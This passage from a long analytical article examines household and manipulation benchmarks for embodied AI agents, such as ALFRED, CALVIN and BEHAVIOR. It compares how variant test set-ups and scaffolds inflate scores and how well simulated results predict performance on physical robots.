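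*Beyond Behaviour* (2026) reports a direct test of how vision-language-action models respond to danger. Researchers showed the models videos of hazards together with a fixed task instruction, then examined their internal activity and first movements. The parts of the networks that process images and language responded to the danger, but the part that generates actions responded much less. Under most conditions, the first movements went mainly towards the danger. The results suggest that a policy can register a hazard without changing what it does, but they can't show how often a robot would cause an accident, because the test covers only initial movements in response to a video.

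A test can also state what the agent must not do. *SENTINEL* (2025) evaluates agents that use general-purpose AI models to plan household tasks, some of them in ALFRED's simulator, and its instructions can list safety constraints as well as goals. If a constraint forbade leaving the stove on, an agent that cooked the potato but left the burner on would meet the goal and violate the constraint. ALFRED's check would count only the cooked potato. Such a test still doesn't show whether an agent would recognise a hazard that nobody had listed.

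### People and time pressure

The agent is alone in ALFRED's kitchens and at CALVIN's desk, so nothing moves unless the agent moves it. Deitke and colleagues describe two navigation challenges from 2020 and 2021 that dropped this assumption. In one, simulated people walked around a home, and the robot had to reach its destination without colliding with them or intruding on their personal space. In the other, the robot could push shoes and boxes out of its way, and its score depended on both reaching the goal and how much it disturbed the scene. ALFRED lacks this kind of conduct measure, but the robots in these challenges had no chores to do. The simulated people also followed a standard rule for avoiding collisions, so they were more careful than a toddler or a dog would be.

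The agents are also under little time pressure. ALFRED and CALVIN limit the number of steps, but the simulator pauses while the agent chooses each one. Taking ten seconds per decision instead of a hundredth of a second doesn't change a policy's score.

BEHAVIOR has a stricter limit on simulated time. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a robot in 2026 had 1.5 times as long as people took on average to do the task by remote control, down from twice as long in 2025. But the simulator's clock also stops while the policy computes. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) allows up to 600 seconds for a single action request and an average of one second of computing time per step, which comes to almost 11 hours for the longest task. The demonstrations have about 30 steps per second, and at that rate the same task would take a physical robot about 22 minutes. A policy could therefore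 be nearly 30 times too slow for real use and still finish within the rules.

### When a narrow test is enough

Defenders of tests like ALFRED usually argue that these tests isolate a skill. If a robot fails to put a hot potato slice on the counter, a developer wants to know whether it misunderstood the instruction, forgot the microwave or dropped the slice. ALFRED removes grasping, which rules out a dropped slice. The BEHAVIOR experts had to watch hundreds of videos to tell such causes apart.

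Narrow tests also need less computing power and are easier to repeat. ALFRED's server can replay every submission, whereas the BEHAVIOR organisers had enough computing power to run only the top few 2026 entries on the hidden test. When Rasouli and colleagues reran RLC with its published model and settings, scores on three tasks differed from the official ones by more than 27 percentage points. They suspect small random differences in how the simulator draws light and shadows. With only ten attempts per task, a few lucky or unlucky ones are enough to produce gaps of this size. A developer checking whether a small change had helped would learn more from a simpler test.

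Simplifications can also be temporary. Deitke and colleagues report that a contest in navigating to a given point was nearly solved in 2019, when robots had perfect information about their position. The organisers then removed this information and made the robots' movements and sensors unreliable. The next winner reached the goal in 28% of episodes, and the 2021 winner in 96%. The first version let researchers work on finding a route before they had to deal with unreliable sensors.

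This defence holds as long as the conclusion is no broader than the test and what the test leaves out doesn't change the skill being measured. ALFRED can show that a system knows a potato has to be sliced before it goes in the microwave. It is less informative about planning for a robot that drops things, because the robot also has to notice the drop, find the slice and decide whether it is still fit to eat. Researchers can use CALVIN to compare two methods of controlling an arm, but not to judge whether either is suitable for a cupboard full of glasses.

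The defence doesn't justify ignoring side effects that the simulators already record. ALFRED's simulator records which cupboards are open at the end, and CALVIN's records how far each block has moved. Developers could report these side effects beside the success rate without making the tasks harder or running more episodes. Measuring other kinds of harm would require a different simulator. In ALFRED, objects move straight into the agent's hand, so no change to the scoring could show whether the agent would have crushed a tomato.

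## How do general-purpose AI models score, and is it the same test?

Papers now report ALFRED scores of up to 86% for agents built on general-purpose AI models. Several tests share the name ALFRED, and the highest scores come from a version that handles much of the task for the agent. Those scores can't be compared directly with the best official score in unseen rooms, which is about 62%, or with the 91% that people score.

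### One chore, three interfaces

ALFWorld, which Shridhar and colleagues released in 2020, turns ALFRED's chores into a text game in which the agent reads a description of what is in front of it and types commands. EB-ALFRED uses camera images, as ALFRED does, but lets the agent choose from a list of ready-made skills. It is part of EmbodiedBench, a 2025 collection of 1,128 test instances in four environments.

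The differences are easiest to see in a single chore, such as "Put a hot potato on the counter", with no slicing. In the original ALFRED, the agent has to walk around the kitchen in short steps to find the potato, mark it in the camera image and pick it up. It then needs eight commands at the microwave and one to put the potato on the counter. Including the pickup, that makes ten commands that act on objects, in addition to the steps and turns.

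In EB-ALFRED, the agent can choose a skill such as "find a potato", and the simulator takes it there. It then picks up the potato by name, without marking any pixels. It still has to open the microwave, put the potato in, close the door and switch the microwave on, so it needs to know the procedure.

In ALFWorld, an agent that knows the potato's location needs only six commands: go to the potato, take it, go to the microwave, heat the potato, go to the counter and put the potato down. The heating command also operates the microwave's door and switch. The text names each object the agent comes across, so the agent never has to recognise a potato by sight.

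A planner called GiG shows how little perception ALFWorld requires. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026) use fixed rules to turn each text description into a graph of objects and their relations. GiG looks up similar situations from past successes, warns the language model when it is stuck in a loop, and has it choose the next command. It improved on earlier methods by up to 15% on ALFWorld. This is evidence of better planning and searching, but GiG would need a vision system to attempt the original ALFRED test.

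Other researchers use small subsets of ALFRED. *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used seven tasks, one of each type, and gave the agent a list of the objects visible within 1.5 metres as well as the camera image.

| Test | What the agent receives | What one action does | What is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ALFRED | Camera image, goal and optional step-by-step instructions | Takes a step, turns, or acts on an object the agent has outlined | Task success, goal conditions and path-weighted versions of both |
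| ALFWorld | Text description of nearby objects, and the goal | Goes to a named place or completes an operation such as heating | Task success |
| EB-ALFRED | Camera image, goal and a list of skills | Carries out a ready-made skill on a named object | Task success |
| AgentSpec's subset | Camera image, goal and a list of visible objects | Carries out one command from a list | Task success and a path-weighted version, on seven tasks |

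### Where the 85.8% comes from

The agent that scores closest to the human 91% comes from Bang, Bae and colleagues' *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (2026). They trained InternVL3-8B, an openly available vision-language model, on ALFRED data. It learned to choose actions, predict whether an action would succeed, recognise when a goal had been met, and work out from two images what had just happened. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on examples where the model had been inconsistent.

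The resulting agent succeeded in 368 of 429 episodes (85.8%). Bang and colleagues started with 134 ALFWorld evaluation tasks and added versions with freer wording, rather than using ALFRED's official test episodes. The tasks cover six of ALFRED's seven types, all except Stack & Place.

The agent also had much less to do. It received the list of subgoals for each task, so it didn't have to plan the chore. To move around, it followed the actions of ALFRED's expert planner, which has access to every object's location, so the agent never had to search for the potato or work out where to stand. It only had to choose the actions on objects, draw a box around each target, and decide when to move on to the next subgoal.

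A simpler version of the model, without most of the extra training, scored 74.6% in the same set-up, 12 points above the best official score in unseen rooms. This suggests that the set-up accounts for much of the result. Bang and colleagues list the human score of 91% in the same table, but the people in that experiment had to find their own way around.

The 11-point gain over the simpler version is better evidence of progress, because both versions had the same help. It shows that training a model to predict the effects of its actions, among other skills, can improve how it handles objects. Bang and colleagues also had the agent sample alternatives after a failed action, which raised the score to 86.5%, a gain of only three episodes.

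### The software around the model

A general-purpose model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it observations, stores its memories and passes its decisions to the simulator. Chen and colleagues built theirs from interchangeable parts so they could change the memory or the reasoning method without changing anything else.

The 17 combinations tried with GPT-5 mini produced 15 successes in 119 attempts at the seven ALFRED tasks. Ten of those successes were on the simplest task, placing a bat on a bed. No combination managed to put two pillows on a sofa, clean a mug and put it on the coffee machine, or examine a pencil under a lamp. The list of visible objects had made recognising things much easier, so poor object recognition alone is unlikely to explain these failures.

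A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, had success rates ranging from 0 without any reasoning method to 0.7 with the best scaffold. That scaffold had the model reason step by step, kept a condensed memory, and used lessons from failed attempts. Qwen3.5-27B's score on ALFRED therefore means little without a description of the scaffold.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The 0.7 is the highest of 34 combinations, so it is probably partly due to luck. Some of the published rates also don't fit the description of the test. They include 0.2 and 0.5, which seven tasks attempted once each can't produce, even after rounding. For GPT-5 mini with one combination of reasoning and memory, the task-by-task results show two successes in seven, or 0.29, but the summary gives 0.4.

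### Ten models in the Embodied Agent Arena

The broadest recent comparison is the Embodied Agent Arena, from October 2026. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 cases from 32 existing sources and a new set of geometry questions. Of these, 660 are questions about fixed images or videos and 340 are interactive tasks, including 20 from ALFRED, 20 from a version of ALFWorld with images, and ten chains from CALVIN.

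For the household tasks, a model writes short Python programs that call functions for looking, searching, walking and handling objects. It sees what each program did before writing the next. It can use up to eight rounds, 120 simulator steps, 20 minutes and 320,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). One program can contain many actions, so the model makes far fewer separate decisions than an agent in the original ALFRED.

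| Model | Planning tasks (157) | ALFRED successes (of 20) | ALFWorld successes (of 20) | Manipulation tasks (182) | CALVIN ATC (10 chains) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.3% | 15 | 14 | 41.8% | 3.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.1% | 14 | 16 | 44.0% | 3.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63.7% | 7 | 6 | 24.7% | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.4% | 3 | 9 | 47.8% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.4% | 2 | 4 | 18.7% | 1.8 |
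| GPT-6 Sol | 44.6% | 3 | 4 | 19.8% | 1.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 36.9% | 3 | 2 | 9.3% | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 31.2% | 1 | 4 | 20.9% | 1.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 19.1% | 1 | 3 | 9.9% | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 19.1% | 0 | 4 | 11.0% | 0.1 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 15 of 20 ALFRED episodes, or 75%, which is again above the best official score. Even if the tests were the same, 20 episodes would be too few to show that Astra was better, since its true success rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. But Claude Opus 5.5 completed only three ALFRED tasks, and a gap of 12 between the two models is too large to attribute to chance.

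All 11 of Astra's failures on ALFRED and ALFWorld came when it ran out of rounds for the episode, so it might have scored higher with more. The official ALFRED test allows 1,000 steps.

### Planning

Astra scored 80.3% on planning, but most of the 157 tasks are not about household robots. Science experiments described in text make up 73 of them, and household programs described in symbols make up another 21. Without these 94 tasks, Astra's score falls to 66.7%, Gemini 4 Argon's to 60.3% and Claude Fable 5.1's to 33.3%. Only eight of the 157 tasks, seven of them symbolic, were solved by all ten models, and 15 were solved by none.

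The text-only tasks help separate planning from vision. DeepSeek solved 28 of the 73 science tasks, and its failures can't come from misreading an image. In one failed task, it had to find an animal and move it. It searched for the word "animal" and used up its eight rounds after taking only 11 of its 100 simulator steps. Opus 5.5 chose a blue jay's egg, which counted as an animal, and finished in 14 steps.

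On ALFRED, heating was especially hard for most models. Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each completed two of the three heating tasks, while the other eight models failed all 24 of their attempts. FILM did better at heating than at simple placement, probably because its template already contained the microwave procedure. The general-purpose models had to work out the procedure themselves, but they may also have struggled because heating takes more steps and uses more of the allowance.

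Some planning failures come from the simulator's names for objects. In one ALFRED task, DeepSeek washed a bar of soap and put it in an object called Bathtub. The goal required BathtubBasin, so DeepSeek met only one of three conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake but then moved the soap to BathtubBasin and passed. Huang and colleagues count DeepSeek's error as choosing the wrong target, but they also describe the task as placing soap in the bathtub, which most people would say DeepSeek did.

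### Perception

A model that answers questions about images well can still do poorly at household tasks. On 220 questions about spatial relations, Qwen 3.8 Max scored 68.9% and Astra 69.4%. On the 63 planning tasks left after excluding the text and symbolic ones, Qwen scored 15.9% and Astra 66.7%. Programming may explain part of this gap, since Qwen's code caused errors in 38 of its 157 planning episodes and Astra's in only one.

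The original ALFRED also requires a model to mark objects precisely, a separate ability that isn't tested when the interface accepts object names. Bang and colleagues tested several 2025 models without further training. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right next action and object 86% of the time, but its boxes had an average IoU of only 0.61 with the correct ones, compared with 0.82 for their own trained model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.02, so low that it may have been giving coordinates in a different format.

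### Control

In the Arena's CALVIN test, models write programs that move the arm, whereas the usual policies are trained on CALVIN's data and output motions directly. Gemini 4 Argon's ATC of 3.3 is far below the 4.8 of the best trained policies and about the same as that of the small model that can't read. Argon's score comes from only ten chains, so its true average could easily be a whole task higher or lower.

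The models also had different round limits. Gemini 4 Argon, Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek had 40 rounds per chain, Fable 5.1 had 16, and the other six, including Astra, had 20. These limits can decide the result, since DeepSeek's only complete chain took 37 rounds and would have failed under Astra's limit of 20. Astra's score of 3.1 may therefore understate its ability relative to Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 3.3.

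Models that completed the first task in a chain often failed a later one. Across all 100 chains, the models completed at least one task in 60, at least two in 40, at least three in 25, at least four in 18 and all five in nine. GPT-6 Sol and Fable 5.1 each completed the first task in seven or eight of their ten chains, but Sol completed a third task in only one chain and Fable in none.

In its complete chain, DeepSeek spent rounds 17 to 27 trying to retrieve a block, and at one point lost progress when the block ended up back near the surface after an attempt to carry it. Opus 5.5 went from retrieving the block to stacking it in two rounds. CALVIN supplies the order of the tasks, so both models had the same plan and differed in how they carried it out.

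In another test, DeepSeek calculated where the gripper should go above a sphere and brought it within 2.8 millimetres of that position, but four later checks found that the gripper wasn't holding the sphere.

Programming errors explain some of the failures. Nearly half of Qwen 3.8 Max's rounds on CALVIN contained invalid Python, so the arm never carried out those programs. But fixing the code was rarely enough. Of the 65 chains with a code error, 62 later ran code without errors, and only three of those 62 fully succeeded. Among 30 chains with no code errors and a complete record, 24 still failed.

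The manipulation ranking also depends on the mix of tasks. Opus 5.5 leads Gemini 4 Argon by 47.8% to 44.0%, but 50 of the 182 tasks come from RoboTwin 2.0, where Opus is stronger. If each of the 13 sources counts equally, Gemini leads by 47.4% to 44.5%. None of the ten models completed any of the five BEHAVIOR-1K tasks.

A general-purpose model can also use a trained policy to move the arm. Huang and colleagues cite PyRUA-Lean, a 2026 system that does this on simulated kitchen tasks. It completed 86.7% of single-skill tasks and 39.4% of tasks that combine several skills. Without the trained policy, these rates fell to 65.6% and 20.0%, so a substantial part of its score came from the policy.

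## Do simulated results predict what a physical robot will do?

A simulator that closely matches a particular robot and its surroundings can rank policies in roughly the same order as tests on the physical robot would. ALFRED and CALVIN serve a different purpose, and there is little direct evidence about how well a score on either predicts performance on a physical robot.

### Three predictions

Suppose that policy A opens CALVIN's drawer in 95% of its attempts and policy B does so in 80%. Someone could draw three conclusions about a physical arm in front of a real drawer:

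- Policy A itself will work if a researcher installs it on the arm unchanged.
- Policy A will do better than policy B, so the ranking carries over.
- Policy A will open the drawer about 95% of the time, so the success rate carries over.

To test the first conclusion, a researcher has to run the same trained policy in simulation and on a physical robot. Researchers rarely do this with CALVIN policies, which have learned from simulated images of one kind of desk. When they take a method from CALVIN to a physical arm, they usually retrain it on demonstrations from that arm, so they test the method but not the policy that was scored in simulation.

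A simulation can rank two policies correctly even if it gets their success rates wrong. If the simulated drawer is stiffer than the real one, both policies will do worse in simulation, but the better one may still score higher. The ranking is enough for a developer choosing between them, but someone deciding whether to let a robot put away the plates needs to know how often it will succeed.

### Matching a simulator to a real robot

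Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, tested how well the ranking of policies in simulation matches their ranking on physical robots. They built SIMPLER (also known as SimplerEnv), a set of simulated tasks that copies two physical set-ups used in many robotics papers, one with a robot made by Google and the other with a small arm called WidowX. They used the simulator only to evaluate the policies, which had learned from recordings of the physical robots.

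The first problem was control, because the same command can move a simulated arm and a physical arm differently. Li and colleagues sent the commands from recorded demonstrations to the simulated arm and measured how far its path strayed from the recorded one. They then searched for the joint stiffness and damping that made the two paths match most closely. Before this tuning, the simulated gripper missed a Coke can that the physical gripper had picked up with the same commands, but afterward it picked up the can too.

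The second problem was appearance. Li and colleagues placed a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects, copied surface textures from photographs onto the objects, and adjusted the arm's colours. They did not try to reproduce every physical detail. For example, they estimated an object's weight from the usual density of its material.

### Measuring the agreement

Let R₁, …, R_N be the success rates of N policies on the physical robot and S₁, …, S_N their success rates in simulation. The Pearson correlation r measures how close the pairs lie to a straight line:

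r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √(Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²)

R̄ and S̄ are the averages. The highest possible value is 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Spearman's correlation ρ is the same calculation applied to the policies' ranks.

Li and colleagues saw a drawback in each. Pearson's r can swing widely on small, chance differences when all the policies are about equally good. Spearman's ρ treats every ranking mistake alike, whether the policies differ by one point or by fifty. They therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

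MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × v(i, j)

Here v(i, j) is 1 if the simulator ranks policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula finds the worst ranking mistake involving it, measured by the difference in real-world success, and averages these over all policies. A lower value is better.

Imagine three policies and two simulators:

| | Physical robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
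|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Policy B | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Policy C | 45% | 30% | 20% |

Simulator 1 reverses B and C, which are only five points apart on the robot. The worst violation is 0 for A and 0.05 for B and C, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.03. Simulator 2 reverses A and B, which are 30 points apart, so its MMRV is (0.30 + 0.30 + 0)/3 = 0.20. Spearman's ρ is 0.5 for both simulators, although a developer who relied on Simulator 2 would choose a much worse policy. Pearson's r does distinguish them in this example, at 0.93 for Simulator 1 and −0.15 for Simulator 2.

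None of these measures requires the simulated success rates to match the real ones. If every simulated rate were half the real one, r would still be 1 and the MMRV would still be 0.

A high correlation can also come from differences between tasks. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates r over 16 method-task pairs. Suppose two methods succeed 90% and 80% of the time on an easy physical task and 20% and 10% on a hard one, but their simulated success rates are 80% and 90% on the easy task and 10% and 20% on the hard one. The simulation ranks the methods wrongly on both tasks, but r over the four pairs is 0.96 because it correctly shows which task is easy. *H2RBench* also reports an MMRV that compares methods within each task, which would reveal the wrong rankings.

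### How well SIMPLER did

Li and colleagues compared six policies on the Google robot's tasks:

| Task | Pearson r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a Coke can | 0.976 | 0.031 |
| Move one object near another | 0.855 | 0.111 |
| Open or close a drawer | 0.942 | 0.027 |
| Average | 0.924 | 0.056 |

A common shortcut in machine learning is to compare a policy's actions with recorded actions it did not train on. This comparison predicted physical success poorly, with an average r of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375. A policy can match a recorded movement closely almost everywhere and still fail because it misses the object by a centimetre.

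The average r of 0.924 looks better than it is, because three of the six policies were the same model, RT-1, at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through and at the end. Almost any reasonable simulator would show that a barely trained policy is worse than a finished one, so the correlation is weaker evidence that SIMPLER can tell two good policies apart.

Further experiments showed that the results depended on how closely the simulation matched the real setup. For the Coke can task, replacing the tuned joint settings with a less accurate set raised the MMRV from 0.031 to 0.100. On the drawer tasks, the MMRV was 0.087 with no visual matching and 0.050 with full visual matching. But when Li and colleagues matched the background and the drawer but not the arm, it was 0.142. They suspect that a visually inconsistent scene can disrupt a policy more than a uniformly artificial one.

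Even with full matching, simulated and physical success rates on the drawer tasks differed by an average of 14 percentage points. Li and colleagues wanted a simulator that developers could use to check whether a change had improved a policy, and did not aim to reproduce the physical success rates.

SIMPLER also predicted some of the conditions that would harm a policy. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base never succeeded with the original arm colours but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the tuned versions. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the change. When Li and colleagues wrapped the physical arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than RT-1-X's. New patterned table surfaces lowered success by an average of 25% on the robot and 24% in simulation, while new plain colours lowered it by 4% and 2% respectively.

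### Newer policies and newer simulators

Later papers sometimes treat this agreement as a permanent property of the simulator. *Chain of World*, for example, introduces its SimplerEnv tests by citing a "strong correlation with real-robot performance". That correlation was measured using policies available in 2024 that had been trained on recordings of physical robots. It may not hold for other policies, such as those trained inside the simulator.

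*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) describes a test with newer policies. Researchers ran five of them, including π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on nine tabletop tasks with a physical Franka arm and in three simulators. They also changed the images, the layout, the wording and the objects. These are the average results over those types of change:

| Simulator | Spearman ρ | Pearson r | MMRV |
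|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.030 |

SIMPLER's correlation (r) was less than half its original value, perhaps partly because the physical arm was not one of the two that SIMPLER simulates. REALM did best, and only REALM ranked the types of change correctly by how much they hurt the policies, with unfamiliar objects hurting most and image changes least. In VLA-Arena, layout changes hurt the policies more than unfamiliar objects did, so a developer who relied on it might have worked on the wrong weakness.

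These figures are rough. Five policies ranked at random would reach a ρ of 0.7 or more about one time in nine, although REALM's 0.70 is an average over four rankings, which is harder to reach by chance. The researchers ran each policy only five times per task and type of change on the physical arm, so each place in a physical ranking rests on about 45 trials, and two policies ten points apart could easily have swapped places.

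The simulator predicted real results better after the researchers trained the policies further on a small amount of data from REALM, with ρ rising from 0.70 to 0.875. A policy that was never trained on simulated images may fail because they are unfamiliar, and a little training fixes this. Too much training makes the policies memorise particular movements, so the simulator no longer shows how well they generalise.

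*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach with more lifelike scenes. A user films a room for two to five minutes, and software turns the video into a 3D scene made of many small coloured discs (Gaussian splatting). Another program generates 3D models of the objects from photographs. The process takes less than an hour. Because the scene is fully three-dimensional, it can also show the view from a camera on the robot's wrist. Most current policies need that view, so they can't be tested in SIMPLER, which uses a flat photograph as its background.

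Jain and colleagues built simulated copies of six physical scenes and ran each policy 20 times per scene on the robot and 50 times in simulation. The main policies were π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and a simpler model. The correlation (r) between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9, and the lowest in any scene was 0.81. With only four policies, unrelated scores would produce an r of at least 0.81 in a given scene about one time in ten, so a high correlation in one scene is weak evidence. High correlations in all six are much stronger evidence, even though the same policies were tested in each.

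This result also required extra training on about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes. Without that training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. Jain and colleagues traced most of the problem to appearance by letting a physical robot move while the policy saw simulated images.

They also tested whether LIBERO scores predict performance on the physical robot. They trained each policy on 90 LIBERO tasks and ran 4,500 episodes per policy, far more than most papers run. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, but their performance on the physical robot ranged from poor to very good. This is direct evidence that a high LIBERO score does not predict good performance on a robot. One reason must be that the scores are too close together to separate the policies. CALVIN scores are more spread out, so the same experiment with CALVIN might give a different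 result.

### The right order with the wrong success rates

*SimFoundry* (2026), another system that builds simulations from real scenes, shows how far apart the second and third predictions can be. These are success rates for three policies on two of its tasks:

| | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 | Pearson r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishes, robot | 100% | 100% | 40% | | |
| Stack dishes, simulation | 34% | 64% | 0% | 0.883 | 0 |
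| Store a marker, robot | 48% | 60% | 32% | | |
| Store a marker, simulation | 4% | 20% | 0% | 0.915 | 0 |

The MMRV is perfect in both tasks, but π0 failed two thirds of its simulated attempts at stacking dishes and none of its physical ones. Someone who took the simulated rate literally would have rejected a policy that worked in every physical attempt. The simulation underestimated the policy's success rate, which is the safer error, but neither r nor the MMRV would reveal an overestimate.

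*SimFoundry* also reports that most policies performed poorly in PolaRiS on the SimFoundry researchers' tasks, particularly after training on physical data for a specific task. A simulator that predicts well for the policies and scenes its developers chose may predict less well for policies and scenes chosen by others.

### Testing on physical robots instead

Some groups avoid the problem by sharing physical tests. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) describes a network of evaluators at seven universities who all use the same type of Franka arm. The evaluators work in their own surroundings, without a fixed list of tasks, and compare policies in pairs. They collected more than 600 pairwise episodes for seven policies. Atreya and colleagues found that these comparisons ranked the policies more accurately than conventional tests at a single site.

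Jain and colleagues compared their PolaRiS scores with RoboArena's independent ranking and found a correlation of r = 0.98. They warn that their scenes cover only a small part of what RoboArena tests, because soft objects and complicated contact are still hard to simulate. Average scores could therefore agree even if the simulated results were far off on tasks such as folding a towel.

Other physical tests are more centralised or cover more kinds of robot. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie et al., 2025) presents a large-scale evaluation by the robotics company Dexmal and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *RoboColosseum* (2026) covers four types of robot at several sites and eight AI systems, including three general-purpose agents that researchers access over the internet. It tests systems both as they are and after training on the task, so readers can tell whether a score was achieved with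 that training.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, published one leaderboard for 42 simulated tasks and another for 18 physical ones. Ten policies appear on both. The ranks below compare those ten by their partial-credit scores:

| Policy | Rank in simulation | Rank on robots | Success in simulation | Success on robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1 | 1 | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| X-VLA | 2 | 5 | 6.5% | 3.3% |
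| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 3 | 4 | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| StarVLA-α | 4 | 8 | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| GalaxeaVLA | 5 | 3 | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| π0 | 6 | 7 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 7 | 6 | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 8 | 2 | 1.1% | 7.2% |
| DM0 | 9 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Spirit v1.5 | 10 | 9 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Spearman's ρ between the simulated and physical-robot rankings is 0.58. π0.5 ranks first and the same two policies rank last in both, but the simulated ranking is unreliable for the policies in between. A developer who kept only the top five policies from the simulation would have discarded InternVLA-A1, which ranked second on the robots.

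This comparison tests the simulator only loosely, because the physical tasks are different and two of the three robots do not appear in the simulation. The extra robots don't explain the disagreement, since ρ is about 0.50 on the one robot that both leaderboards use. Luck and the choice of tasks probably matter more. InternVLA-A1 succeeded in 13 of 180 physical trials, and 11 of those successes came from stacking bowls and standing up bottles. Papers that report simulated and physical scores side by side often make the same kind of loose comparison.

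### CALVIN methods on a physical arm

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Trajectory-guided Policy for Long-horizon Robot Manipulation*, report both CALVIN scores and trials on a physical Franka arm. Their method, DTP, predicts the gripper's path across the camera image, then uses that path to choose the robot's movements. DTP builds on GR-1, so the most useful comparison is between those two.

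| | CALVIN, D→D | CALVIN, ABC→D | Physical arm, successes in 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTP | 3.55 | 3.43 | 42 |
| GR-1 | 2.65 | 3.06 | 24 |
| ACT | – | – | 26 |
| BAKU | – | – | 12 |

DTP beat GR-1 on both CALVIN and the physical arm, and its lead of 18 successes on the arm is too large to be chance. But only these two methods have scores on both, and two methods would rank in the same order half the time even if CALVIN scores were unrelated to performance on the arm. Fan and colleagues also tested MT-ACT, a multi-task relative of ACT, on CALVIN. It scored 3.03 in D→D, above GR-1, and ACT narrowly beat GR-1 on the arm. These results are consistent with CALVIN predicting physical performance, but they add very little evidence for it.

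The physical tasks were picking up bread and a strawberry, opening a bin, and opening and closing a drawer. Fan and colleagues collected 1,086 new demonstrations of these tasks and retrained each method. Their results therefore concern the second prediction, that the better method in simulation is also better on a physical robot. They cannot show whether a policy trained in CALVIN would work on the arm.

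With ten trials per task, the results for single tasks are imprecise. Even with 20 trials, a robot that succeeds 10 times has a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 73% for its true success rate. DTP picked up the bread eight times and GR-1 seven, which does not show that either is better. DTP's clearest advantages were on the bin, which it opened nine times to GR-1's two, and on the drawer.

A larger collection of such papers would be biased, because a new method usually ranks first in its own paper, both in simulation and on robots. The two rankings would agree at the top even if CALVIN had no predictive value. In a fairer test, people with no stake in the result would run several existing methods in simulation and on robots.

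RoboDojo comes closer to this because its organisers tested other teams' policies under the same conditions. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which scored 4.80 on CALVIN, succeeded in 7 of 180 physical trials. The tasks, which included inserting a charger and hanging up mugs with two arms, were much harder than opening a drawer. The low rate shows that the CALVIN score is of little use for predicting success on harder tasks, though it doesn't contradict that score.

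### A correlation between two tests

*RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models with questions about robot scenes, such as what an object is for or how a robot should grasp it. Luo and colleagues turned eight of these models into policies and tested them in CALVIN's ABC→D setting. The models' scores on questions about objects had a correlation of 0.884 with the policies' ATC. This correlation is not evidence about physical robots, because CALVIN is a simulation.

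Many of RoboBench's pictures come from physical robots, but CALVIN is a simulation, so this result only shows a correlation between two tests. If recognising a red block raises scores on both, the scores will correlate whether or not that ability is enough to operate a robot. The same object scores had a correlation of 0.011 with success on LIBERO's long tasks, so they do not even predict simulated performance in general.

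The correlation with CALVIN also depends on a difference between two model families. Both PaliGemma models scored below 19% on the object questions and about 3.5 on CALVIN, while all six Qwen models scored above 41% on the questions and between 3.86 and 4.14 on CALVIN. Among the Qwen models, the correlation is −0.23. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had the lowest object score of the six and the highest CALVIN score. RoboBench may help a developer choose between families, but these data don't support using it to choose a model within a family.

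### ALFRED and scanned homes

The first prediction doesn't apply to an unmodified ALFRED agent. Its pick-up command has no physical equivalent, so a researcher would have to add a grasping system, and any success rate would also depend on that system. The parts that interpret the instruction, map the room and choose the next subtask could still be useful on a robot.

In *ReALFRED*, Kim, Min and colleagues tested whether ALFRED methods work in more realistic homes. They kept the household chores and free-form instructions but used 3D scans of real homes, with several rooms and more space to search. The ALFRED methods did worse on every measure.

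The decline suggests that ALFRED scores overstate how well these methods would find their way around a real home. It doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the realistic images and how much from the larger spaces. Better object recognition might be enough if the images are the cause, but if the larger spaces are, the agent needs a better way to search. ReALFRED is still a simulation, so a physical robot would face these difficulties as well as slipping wheels, failed grasps and doors that stick.

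### From benchmark to deployment

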